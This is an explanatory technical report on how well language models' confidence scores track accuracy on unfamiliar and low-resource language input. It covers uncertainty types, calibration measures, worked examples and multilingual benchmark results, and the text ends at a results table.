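# Calibration of language models' epistemic uncertainty on out-of-distribution and low-resource input

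## What do uncertainty, calibration and unfamiliar input mean here?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. People use these models to answer questions, translate, sort documents and write programs, but some of the output is wrong. If each answer came with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, a person or a program could decide which answers to accept and which to check. A model is calibrated when these estimates match how often its answers are correct. For example, of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct, 80% are correct.

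Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that the usual methods for producing such numbers assume that new inputs resemble those used to build and check the system. A question in a language that barely appears in the training text breaks that assumption, as does a report full of unfamiliar jargon.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns the tokens so far into long lists of numbers called hidden states and uses the last one to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The system then picks the next token, either the most likely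 one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question x and the tokens before it:

p(answer | x) = p(token 1 | x) × p(token 2 | token 1, x) × …

Long answers therefore score low even when each token is likely. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.60, and twenty have 0.36, so researchers often correct for length.

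The same text can take many more tokens in one language than in another, because tokenizers split some languages into smaller pieces. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures this on 997 translated sentences by dividing the token count in each language by the count in English. For Shan, which is spoken mainly in Myanmar, the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 needs 19 times as many tokens as for English. The tokenizer of Multilingual BERT, an older model, needs fewer than half as many for Shan as for English, so the penalty depends on both the language and the tokenizer. Among languages with few speakers, those written in Latin script mostly avoid the penalty, but it is large for those in other scripts.

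Across 10 models and 16 African languages, *The Token Tax* (2025) finds that accuracy tends to be lower where tokenizers split words into more tokens, though the link is statistically significant in only about half of the combinations of model and subject. Languages whose words are split this way usually also have little training text, so it is hard to say how much the splitting itself lowers accuracy.

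### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (natural language processing), use a mistranslation to introduce two kinds of uncertainty. In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli described *canali* on the surface of Mars. The word can mean artificial canals or natural channels. English translations used "canals", and the idea of an irrigated Mars entered popular culture.

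Suppose a translation system has learned both meanings of *canali* and is given only that word. Both translations are valid, and further training would not settle which one Schiaparelli meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much the model learns, because the input allows several outcomes. Now suppose the training data paired *canali* only with "canals". This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and which more data or a better model could reduce. Ulmer and colleagues note that a neural translator may fall back on the most likely translation in its training data. It would probably output "canals" with a high probability, because its training data contained no other translation.

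Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what information the analysis makes available to the model. If the first system is given Schiaparelli's whole article, the ambiguity may disappear. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, which becomes partly predictable to anyone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

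The definitions in the literature also contradict each other. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a yes-or-no question for which training has left only two candidate models, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if it is defined as the number of candidates left. A third definition uses the input's distance from the training data, and applying it to this example would require knowing how much data lay nearby.

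Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are worth keeping, provided that people who use them state their purpose. This report uses them to ask whether more data or a better model would have helped, which is hard to tell from a model's output. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) observe that vague prompts, random sampling and multiple valid answers all affect the same signals, and they treat the distinction as an approximate tool for analysis.

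### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from uncertainty, which describes how spread out the possible answers to a question are rather than how likely one particular answer is to be correct. Low uncertainty usually comes with high confidence, but a system that samples at random can draw an unlikely answer from a narrow distribution, in which case both are low.

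Write C for the confidence in an answer, and let f be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Calibration is perfect when, for every value c,

E[f | C = c] = c

where E stands for the average over inputs and answers. A single answer therefore cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Only a population of answers can, and the choice of population matters a good deal. Imagine that a model marks some answers 80%, and that of these it gets 90% right in English and 50% right in Shan. With three English questions for every Shan one, 80% of the marked answers are right. The model is calibrated on the mixture and wrong about both languages.

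Calibration also doesn't measure how well confidence scores identify which answers to keep. A model that answers 30% of Shan questions correctly and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones is called discrimination, and a signal can have either property without the other.

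Confidence can come from several signals, which differ mainly in the access they require:

- Answer probability: the probability of the answer's tokens, often corrected for length. It needs an interface that returns token probabilities.
- Entropy: the sum of −p log p over the possible answers, which is zero when one answer takes all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. It needs the probabilities of the alternatives as well.
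- A stated percentage: the prompt asks for a figure and the model writes "95%". It needs only the text of the reply.
- Agreement between sampled answers: how often the same answer returns when the model answers repeatedly with some randomness. It needs several runs but no view of the internals.
- A probe on hidden states: a small classifier, often a linear one, that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether the answer is right. It needs those internals and, as a rule, a stock of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong.
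- Disagreement between models: how far the predictions of several models for the same input differ. It needs all of those models, or several variants of one, and a run of each.

The choice of confidence measure often depends first on what a model's interface returns, and only then on the measure's quality. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists the interfaces of OpenAI, Claude and Bedrock among those that return no token probabilities, which leaves stated percentages and repeated sampling. Both produce few distinct values. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different percentages, and it gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Agreement among four samples is coarser still, with at most four possible values, and it costs four times as much as asking for the answer alone.

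Sampling has a further difficulty with free text, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, described by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addresses this by grouping answers by meaning. The system samples about ten answers, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The system then computes entropy over the groups, so ten phrasings of one fact count as full agreement. The method catches arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one run to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a low semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not suit mistakes a model has learned consistently. The sampling also takes a lot of compute, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids much of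 it by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states.

Researchers have not settled which of these signals is best. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, after a correction step for the stated percentages, they do best for one of its three models and probes generally do best for the other two. Some earlier comparisons favored stated percentages over token probabilities, while others found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) suggests one reason is that the better signal can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are identical.

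### The ways input can be unfamiliar

Input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the data used to train the model or the data used to calibrate its confidence. For example, a model may have trained on plenty of Swahili, but if its confidence was calibrated only on English questions, Swahili input is still OOD for the calibration.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) reviewed 449 papers and sorted them partly by what is new in the test. Three kinds of novelty matter most here.

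One kind of unfamiliar input is a new language, dialect or script. Multilingual BERT, given labelled examples only in English, transfers a task well to languages in other scripts but has systematic trouble with languages whose word order differs from English, such as Japanese. Dialects raise the same issue on a smaller scale, for instance when a system built on Standard American English is given African-American English.

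Input can also be unfamiliar because it combines known words and rules in a way that never appeared in the training data. Experimenters create such cases by, for example, removing one grammatical environment from the training text and then testing the model on it.

The third kind is a new subject or register: medical text, telephone calls, or writing from a later year than the training data.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an input is new to a large model, because the companies that train these models seldom publish the data. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of invented words meant to test whether a model can inflect a word it has never seen. Nobody outside those companies can check that the words were absent from the training text. Ulmer and colleagues also consider the usual division into "near" and "far" OOD input somewhat arbitrary for language, since the input could differ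 in anything from its language to the age group of its writers.

### What changes when the input changes

Statisticians classify these situations by what stays fixed. Let x be the input and y the correct output. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y | x), the relation between an input and its correct output, stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift. Others, including Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, reserve that name for a change in how common each label is. When both p(x) and p(y | x) change, Hupkes and colleagues call it full shift.

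A new language can fall under more than one of these types of shift. Translating a multiple-choice chemistry question into Shan doesn't change the correct option, which looks like covariate shift. But if the model has to continue a Shan sentence, the likely next words are entirely different, which is closer to full shift.

Calibration also depends on how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, which covariate shift may or may not change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes sub-population shift, in which the data consist of groups such as American and British English. A change in the mix of groups can be enough to harm calibration. The model above is right 90% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Shan. If the proportions are reversed to one English question for every three Shan ones, the answers marked 80% are right only 60% of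 the time, although the model treats every question exactly as before.

Dong and colleagues prove that calibration carries over from an old source of inputs to a new one if and only if, at every level of confidence, the inputs given that confidence have the same average true probability of the outcome in both sources. The sources may differ in any other way.

Their example has one input number X, which clusters around −0.5 in the old data and around +0.5 in the new. The model's confidence in the first of two classes is 1 − 0.25X², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|X|. Both curves are symmetric around zero, so the shift doesn't change the calibration error. At both X = −1 and X = +1, for example, confidence is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5, so the model is overconfident by 25 points.

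A model can therefore stay well calibrated even when its accuracy falls. If it drops from 80% correct in English to 50% in a new language and its confidence falls to match, a given confidence score still indicates the same chance of being correct. The model becomes miscalibrated when answers given with the same confidence as before are correct less often.

### Low-resource is a different property

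The sense of "low-resource language" that matters for calibration is a language with little text or few labelled examples available for training, but papers use the term much more loosely. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, collected 868 papers that use "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, read 150 of them closely, and found little agreement on the meaning. Some papers apply the term to any task with few labels. Others take a language with plenty of data and discard some to simulate scarcity. When papers use the term to describe languages themselves, their criteria include money and politics, the number of speakers or trained linguists, missing software, and how much say the community has. The most common criterion is a lack of labelled data, at about 40%.

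Definitions of "low-resource" also vary. Ulmer and colleagues cite one for grammatical parsing that sets the threshold at 5,000 annotated sentences, and another that reserves the term for languages with many speakers and a written tradition but little language technology. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes the use of the label for Arabic, Dutch and even Chinese, which has 1.2 billion speakers.

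Low-resource and out-of-distribution (OOD) input overlap but are not the same. Nigatu and colleagues quote a grouping that divides low-resource languages by whether the large multilingual models of the time had covered them in training. Input in a covered language is scarce but not unfamiliar to the model. English tweets are OOD for a classifier trained on English news, even though English is not low-resource. A model trained on a small sample of English sentences and tested on more of the same kind has scarce data but no distribution shift. Shan is both low-resource and OOD for a model trained almost entirely on English. A poor result "on low-resource languages" can therefore reflect scarce data, a shift, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the label alone.

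### Why unfamiliar input ought to raise epistemic uncertainty

Many settings of a model's parameters can fit its training text equally well. Almost all of them give about the same predictions for everyday English, but their predictions differ for a language with only a few stray sentences in that text. Which setting a model ends up with depends partly on chance during training, and more text in the language would narrow the choice, so this uncertainty is epistemic by the definition above. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a mainly English model may show high epistemic uncertainty on a low-resource language, and that more multilingual data can reduce it. Ulmer and colleagues likewise write that plausible versions of a model should in theory disagree particularly strongly on OOD input.

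The argument establishes that the uncertainty exists, but not that a confidence signal will reflect it. Most of the signals are computed from the output of a single network trained to match its training text, and nothing obvious constrains them on input unlike that text. Liu and colleagues expect a model's ignorance of an unfamiliar topic to often produce confident errors. The hopeful expectation is that accuracy falls on unfamiliar input and confidence falls by about as much.

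## How can one tell whether an uncertainty estimate is right?

To check this expectation, researchers collect a model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the confidence scores. They usually summarize the comparison with three measures. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and fᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

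### The three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from perfect calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. An ECE of 0.03 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 3 percentage points on average.

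The Brier score measures how far each confidence score lies from the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − fᵢ)²

If an answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected squared error of a confidence c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest only when c equals p, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) is not one, because uninformative confidence scores can also bring it to zero.

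AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Two scores can therefore have similar AUROC but very different ECE. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) compared two confidence scores from the model Ministral-3-8B on English trivia questions: the probability of the answer's tokens, and the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.88 for the token probabilities and 0.90 for the other score, but the ECE was 31 points for the first and 6 for the second.

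### An example in two languages

Suppose a model answers 900 questions in English and 100 in Swahili, and gives every answer 80% confidence. It gets 720 of the English answers right (80%) and 50 of the Swahili ones (50%). Its overall accuracy is 77%, so the pooled ECE is 3 points, but the ECE on Swahili alone is 30. The pooled figure is low because Swahili makes up a tenth of the test.

An obvious fix is to give every Swahili answer 50% confidence, which lowers the ECE to 0 both on Swahili and on the whole test. Users then know to trust Swahili answers less, but they still can't tell which of the 100 to check, because right and wrong answers have the same score. For the same reason, the AUROC on Swahili is still 0.5.

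A score can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. If every right Swahili answer scores 90% and every wrong one scores 80%, a cutoff at 85% would remove every error. The scores are still far off as probabilities, because none of the answers marked 80% are right.

| Confidence on the 100 Swahili answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all | 30 points | 0.34 | 0.5 |
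| 50% for all | 0 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% if right, 80% if wrong | 45 points | 0.325 | 1.0 |

Pooling distorts AUROC too. After the repair, the AUROC over all 1,000 answers rises from 0.5 to 0.58, although the scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either language. The rise comes entirely from English answers having a higher score and being right more often. Xia and colleagues produced a stronger version of this effect in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. A score based only on the question's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 1 point. Languages differ in difficulty for a model, so a multilingual test needs to report each measure separately for each language.

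Estienne and colleagues argue that comparing the AUROC of two systems that give different answers is like comparing results on two different datasets. The same applies to one model tested in two languages. A lower AUROC in Swahili could mean that the uncertainty score is worse there, or that the errors are harder to spot. Comparing two uncertainty scores on the same Swahili answers avoids this problem.

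### Where the measurement goes wrong

ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin from 80 to 100% might hold 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 92% are right, and 50 at 98%, of which 88% are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every score is 10 points off. Narrower bins would reveal this, but each would hold fewer answers. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) gives conditions under which ECE converges to the true calibration error, and they require both many bins and many answers in them.

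Tests in low-resource languages are often small, which inflates ECE. The formula adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations accumulate instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE is still about 10 points on average. With 1,000 answers it is about 3. Measured ECE can therefore be 7 points higher on a Swahili test with 100 answers than on an English test with 1,000, even if the model is perfectly calibrated in both languages. Using English samples of the same size as the Swahili test makes the comparison fairer. The 30-point error in the example is well beyond chance, since all 100 answers share one bin and the standard error of their accuracy is only 5 points.

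Translating an English test for a language that has none of its own creates another problem. If the translation garbles a tenth of the questions so badly that the answer key no longer fits, a model that gets 80% of the sound questions right will score 72%. Its 80% confidence will then look 8 points too high, even though it was correct for the sound questions. Translation can also hide problems, because a question about American history keeps its subject when translated into Swahili, and evaluators may learn little about the model's confidence on questions Swahili speakers actually ask.

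Measuring calibration also requires deciding which answers are right, and for free text a program or another language model usually does this. Estienne and colleagues marked the answers to 455 questions from TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, by hand. They found that the automatic labels were often wrong and that these errors had greatly affected the ranking of systems. A model may well judge answers less accurately in a language that was rare in its training data. Suppose it rejects 10% of right answers in English and 30% in Swahili, and never accepts a wrong one. The measured accuracy in the example is then 72% in English and 35% in Swahili, and the repaired Swahili confidence of 50% looks 15 points too high. Having speakers of each language mark a sample by hand would show that the judge's error rates differ between the languages.

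Some evaluations test whether a score detects OOD input, which avoids having to mark answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes this practice in image classification, where researchers say they want to catch a classifier's errors but test whether their methods detect a shift in the data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that a model can be right on unfamiliar input and wrong on familiar input. In the example, a detector that flagged every Swahili question and nothing else would detect the unfamiliar language perfectly. But it would discard 50 right answers and let through 180 of the 230 wrong ones, because most of the errors are in English. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.58.

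Uncertainty about the answer is also an unreliable sign that input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently assign an airplane to one of them. Examining the network's internal features doesn't necessarily help. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, a task that didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they then showed it dogs, a standard method that measures distance from the training data in those internal features detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

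### What can be tested about epistemic uncertainty

A confidence score can be checked against whether the answer is right, but an estimate of epistemic uncertainty has no such outcome to compare it with, because nobody observes how much of a model's uncertainty more data would have removed.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) uses an X-ray example to show why ordinary test data, with one label per input, can't reveal whether a model's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. In the example, a model gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. If every scan is truly ambiguous, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell which are which, the uncertainty is epistemic. In both cases, the labels are an even mix of yes and no,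 and the model is perfectly calibrated.

Two independent labels per scan would distinguish the cases, because labels for ambiguous scans disagree half the time and labels for clear scans never do. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues build a method on this idea. They prove that if the method's predictions match the distribution of such labels closely enough, its aleatoric estimate is right on average over the inputs that receive the same prediction. They tested it on image classification. For translation, several independent translations of each sentence could serve the same purpose, but they are expensive to collect.

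Without repeated labels, researchers can still test whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty behaves as it should. For example, it should fall as training data grows, so a researcher can train a model on 1,000 Swahili sentences, then on 10,000, and see whether the estimate drops. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines the reducible part of uncertainty as the entropy of the model's current prediction minus the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data. It also shows that the most popular estimate, a mutual-information formula for disagreement among models, can be far from this quantity.

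The estimate should also be higher on unfamiliar input, but a higher value there is weak evidence that the estimate measures missing knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD input about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did.

A more useful test is whether the estimate predicts avoidable errors, those a better-informed model would not make. Most work on language models uses a looser test. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that many methods aim at epistemic uncertainty without saying so, and that researchers usually judge them by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) tests only factual and mathematical questions with clear-cut answers and treats the remaining aleatoric uncertainty as negligible. Ignoring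 it seems reasonable for arithmetic but would not work for translation, where many different outputs can be right.

These estimates may miss some epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, split a model's expected error into noise in the data, variation between trained models, and bias, which is the error that remains when the variation is averaged out. Estimates based on disagreement capture only variation. In their demonstration, an ensemble of networks learns a curve whose left side is hard to fit but has almost no noise. The networks make similar errors there, so the epistemic estimate stays low when it should be high, and the error is counted as noise instead. The same could happen if several models make the same mistake about Swahili.

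### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a test that needs only ordinary labels. It applies to a set of models, such as an ensemble, in which each model gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. An ordinary calibration check groups inputs by the average of these probabilities. Hoarau groups them by the whole set of predictions and calls the ensemble epistemically calibrated if, in every group,

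P(yes | the models' predictions) = the average of those predictions

An equivalent condition uses the variance of the models' predictions, which serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If r is the observed frequency of "yes" in a group, the average of (r − prediction)² over the models must equal this variance.

Suppose two models make predictions on two groups of inputs of equal size. In the first group, both models predict 0.8, and the outcome is "yes" 90% of the time. In the second, one predicts 0.6 and the other 1.0, and the outcome is "yes" 70% of the time. The models' average prediction is 0.8 in both groups and the overall frequency of "yes" is 80%, so an ordinary check finds no error. Hoarau's check finds one because it compares the variance of the predictions in each group with their average squared distance from the observed frequency. These figures are 0 and 0.01 where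 the models agree, and 0.04 and 0.05 where they disagree. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by group size, so in this example the EECE is 0.01.

Hoarau first tested the measure on artificial data with two overlapping classes. Most of the Bayesian and ensemble methods did well, but random forests, which average many decision trees, did poorly. Their EECE rose almost tenfold as Hoarau added noise to the training data, and fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that Hoarau split into ten yes-or-no tasks, random forests were again the worst of the methods that the test was designed for. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did fairly well. None of the experiments involved language models. The test would also be difficult to apply to a large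 ensemble, because the number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the number of models.

A more basic limitation follows from the definition. The test can expose a misleading spread, but passing it doesn't show that the spread measures missing knowledge. Suppose a model gives every Swahili answer a 50% chance of being right, and half of the answers are right. An ensemble of five identical copies of that model passes perfectly, because its variance and its squared distance from the observed frequency are both zero. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero, even if more Swahili training data would make many of its answers right. Hoarau proves that once an ensemble is epistemically calibrated, its spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the average provides.

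### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Kirchhof and colleagues think that splitting a language model's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic number is the wrong goal for chatbots, both because the definitions conflict and because the two estimates are so similar in practice. In the experiments they cite, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods, and at the upper end the estimates put inputs in almost exactly the same order.

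Better estimators may not be enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which total uncertainty is not the sum of the two, even for a simple linear model. They also note that a model with little information about a subject can't determine how noisy that subject is. This seems especially relevant to low-resource languages. A model trained on very little Shan has no good basis for estimating whether a Shan sentence has one acceptable translation or several.

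Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the available information can change during a conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country, the uncertainty about the date is irreducible until the chatbot can ask which country the user means. They would rather study how a chatbot should handle missing information, ask questions and explain its uncertainty in words. They see more use for the split in training, particularly for choosing which new data to collect. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also finds the split too crude for language models, and sorts uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the way the system picks tokens.

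The response in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* is to widen the concept. It counts as epistemic any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, where an experiment can be a clarifying question, a different prompt template or a new set of worked examples in the prompt. For an input x, an answer Y and added context C, the reducible amount is

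H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)]

which is the entropy of the answer before the context arrives, minus the average entropy afterwards. Suppose the film opened on different dates in two countries, and the chatbot finds both dates equally likely. The entropy is 1 bit. If naming the country settles the date, asking removes the whole bit. If the chatbot doesn't know the dates, it removes much less.

This gives researchers something to measure, but they have to think of each possible source of uncertainty in advance and obtain the clarifications or examples to test it. It also changes the meaning of "epistemic". Some earlier work called the drop in entropy after a clarification aleatoric, because the ambiguity lies in the input. It is still aleatoric under the narrower definition, which counts uncertainty as epistemic only if more training data or a better model would reduce it. The dispute is therefore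 partly about terminology, and the measurement is useful whichever term is used.

Experiments suggest that clarifying a question can partly separate uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorted uncertain questions by whether the cause seemed to be ambiguity, missing knowledge or both, and then clarified them. Uncertainty fell most for the ambiguous questions and least where knowledge was missing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a separate ambiguity signal helps to predict errors from uncertainty, although training its models requires examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or not.

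Without such a step, the usual signals mix the two. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), questions with several right answers raise a model's uncertainty even when its answer is right, so these correct answers look like errors. Ambiguous questions can instead produce low uncertainty, because the model settles on one reading and answers it consistently. *MAQA* (2024) likewise finds that AUROC falls when questions have several correct answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore measures ambiguity from the possible readings of a question, before the model answers, and detects it better and with less computation than methods that compare answers.

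In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) look inside the model for the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in ..." has essentially one continuation, whereas "Vänern is ..." has many. To label such cases automatically, they ran a small model and a much larger one on the same text. When the small model was uncertain about the next token and the large one was nearly certain, they labelled the uncertainty epistemic, because a better model could remove it. When both models were uncertain, they labelled it "aleatoric-like".

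Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the small model's hidden states alone. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. The small model's own entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the same tokens, which they had chosen from a narrow range of entropy to make the task harder. So the hidden states contained information about what was knowable that the output entropy did not.

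The probes also worked on other kinds of text without retraining, but less well. The AUROC was 0.79 on code and 0.81 on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. For a smaller pair of models from the Pythia family, the AUROC dropped from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code. These tests excluded borderline cases. When Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues included them, the LLaMA probe's accuracy on Wikipedia fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

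They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put a candidate next token into the prompt as a hint and measured whether the small model followed it. They expected the model to follow the hint more readily when it lacked knowledge than when many continuations were possible. The method gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 for the LLaMA models but was close to chance for Pythia.

The labels are least reliable where the models have the least knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge, and that their labels count the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric-like. If neither model was trained on much Shan text, both will be uncertain about the next word of a Shan sentence, and the method will classify that uncertainty as irreducible even where training on more Shan text would have removed it.

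## How reliable is confidence in languages with little training data?

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy in languages that are rare in its training text. Most have found worse calibration outside English, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and on how they measured confidence. Confidence can be too low as well as too high.

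### The first studies

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues tested multilingual encoders, which are fairly small models that classify text rather than continue it. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), they found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages structured very differently from English.

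*Confidently Wrong* (Krause, Tufa and colleagues, 2023) examined how certain GPT-3.5 sounded when it answered factual questions from memory in a range of languages, including low-resource ones. The model did well in high-resource languages and much worse in lower-resource ones, but it expressed exaggerated certainty in all of them.

*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared general questions with questions about a particular culture, in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. The general questions covered trivia, arithmetic, common sense and science. GPT-4 translated them from English, and the researchers discarded those whose translations differed in meaning. They measured confidence by the length-corrected probability of the answer, the probability of "true" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct, and the percentage confidence the model stated.

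Averaged over the general questions and the three signals, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 23 points in English, about 30 in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 41 in Thai, which has the least training text of the five. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 23 points in English and French and about 34 in the other three. AUROC hardly changed with language, staying between 0.68 and 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.64 and 0.68 for Llama. Both models' signals therefore ranked answers about as well in Thai as in English, though not very well in either. The confidence values were further from actual accuracy in Thai.

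English did not have this advantage on the 857 questions about the society, history and geography of places where one of the five languages is spoken. On these questions, the models' answers were most accurate and their confidence was most reliable when Xue and colleagues asked in the local language, such as Japanese for questions about Japan.

*On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) measured the calibration of models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. The tests covered data like the training data, data from other sources, and languages other than the one in which the model had learned the task. The models were poorly calibrated in languages other than English. For LLaMA-2, including worked examples in the prompt improved calibration on multilingual data.

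### A benchmark of more than 100 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of general-purpose models, and a later revision added newer ones. It covers eight model families on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMMLU has exam questions on many subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. Humans translated both sets. Every prompt contained eight worked examples in the test language, and confidence was the probability that the model gave to the letter of its chosen option.

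The table gives results on MMMLU, with 1,000 questions per language. The second column of each pair is the average over the 14 languages other than English.

| Model | ECE in English (points) | ECE elsewhere (points) | AUROC in English | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
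| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.6 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

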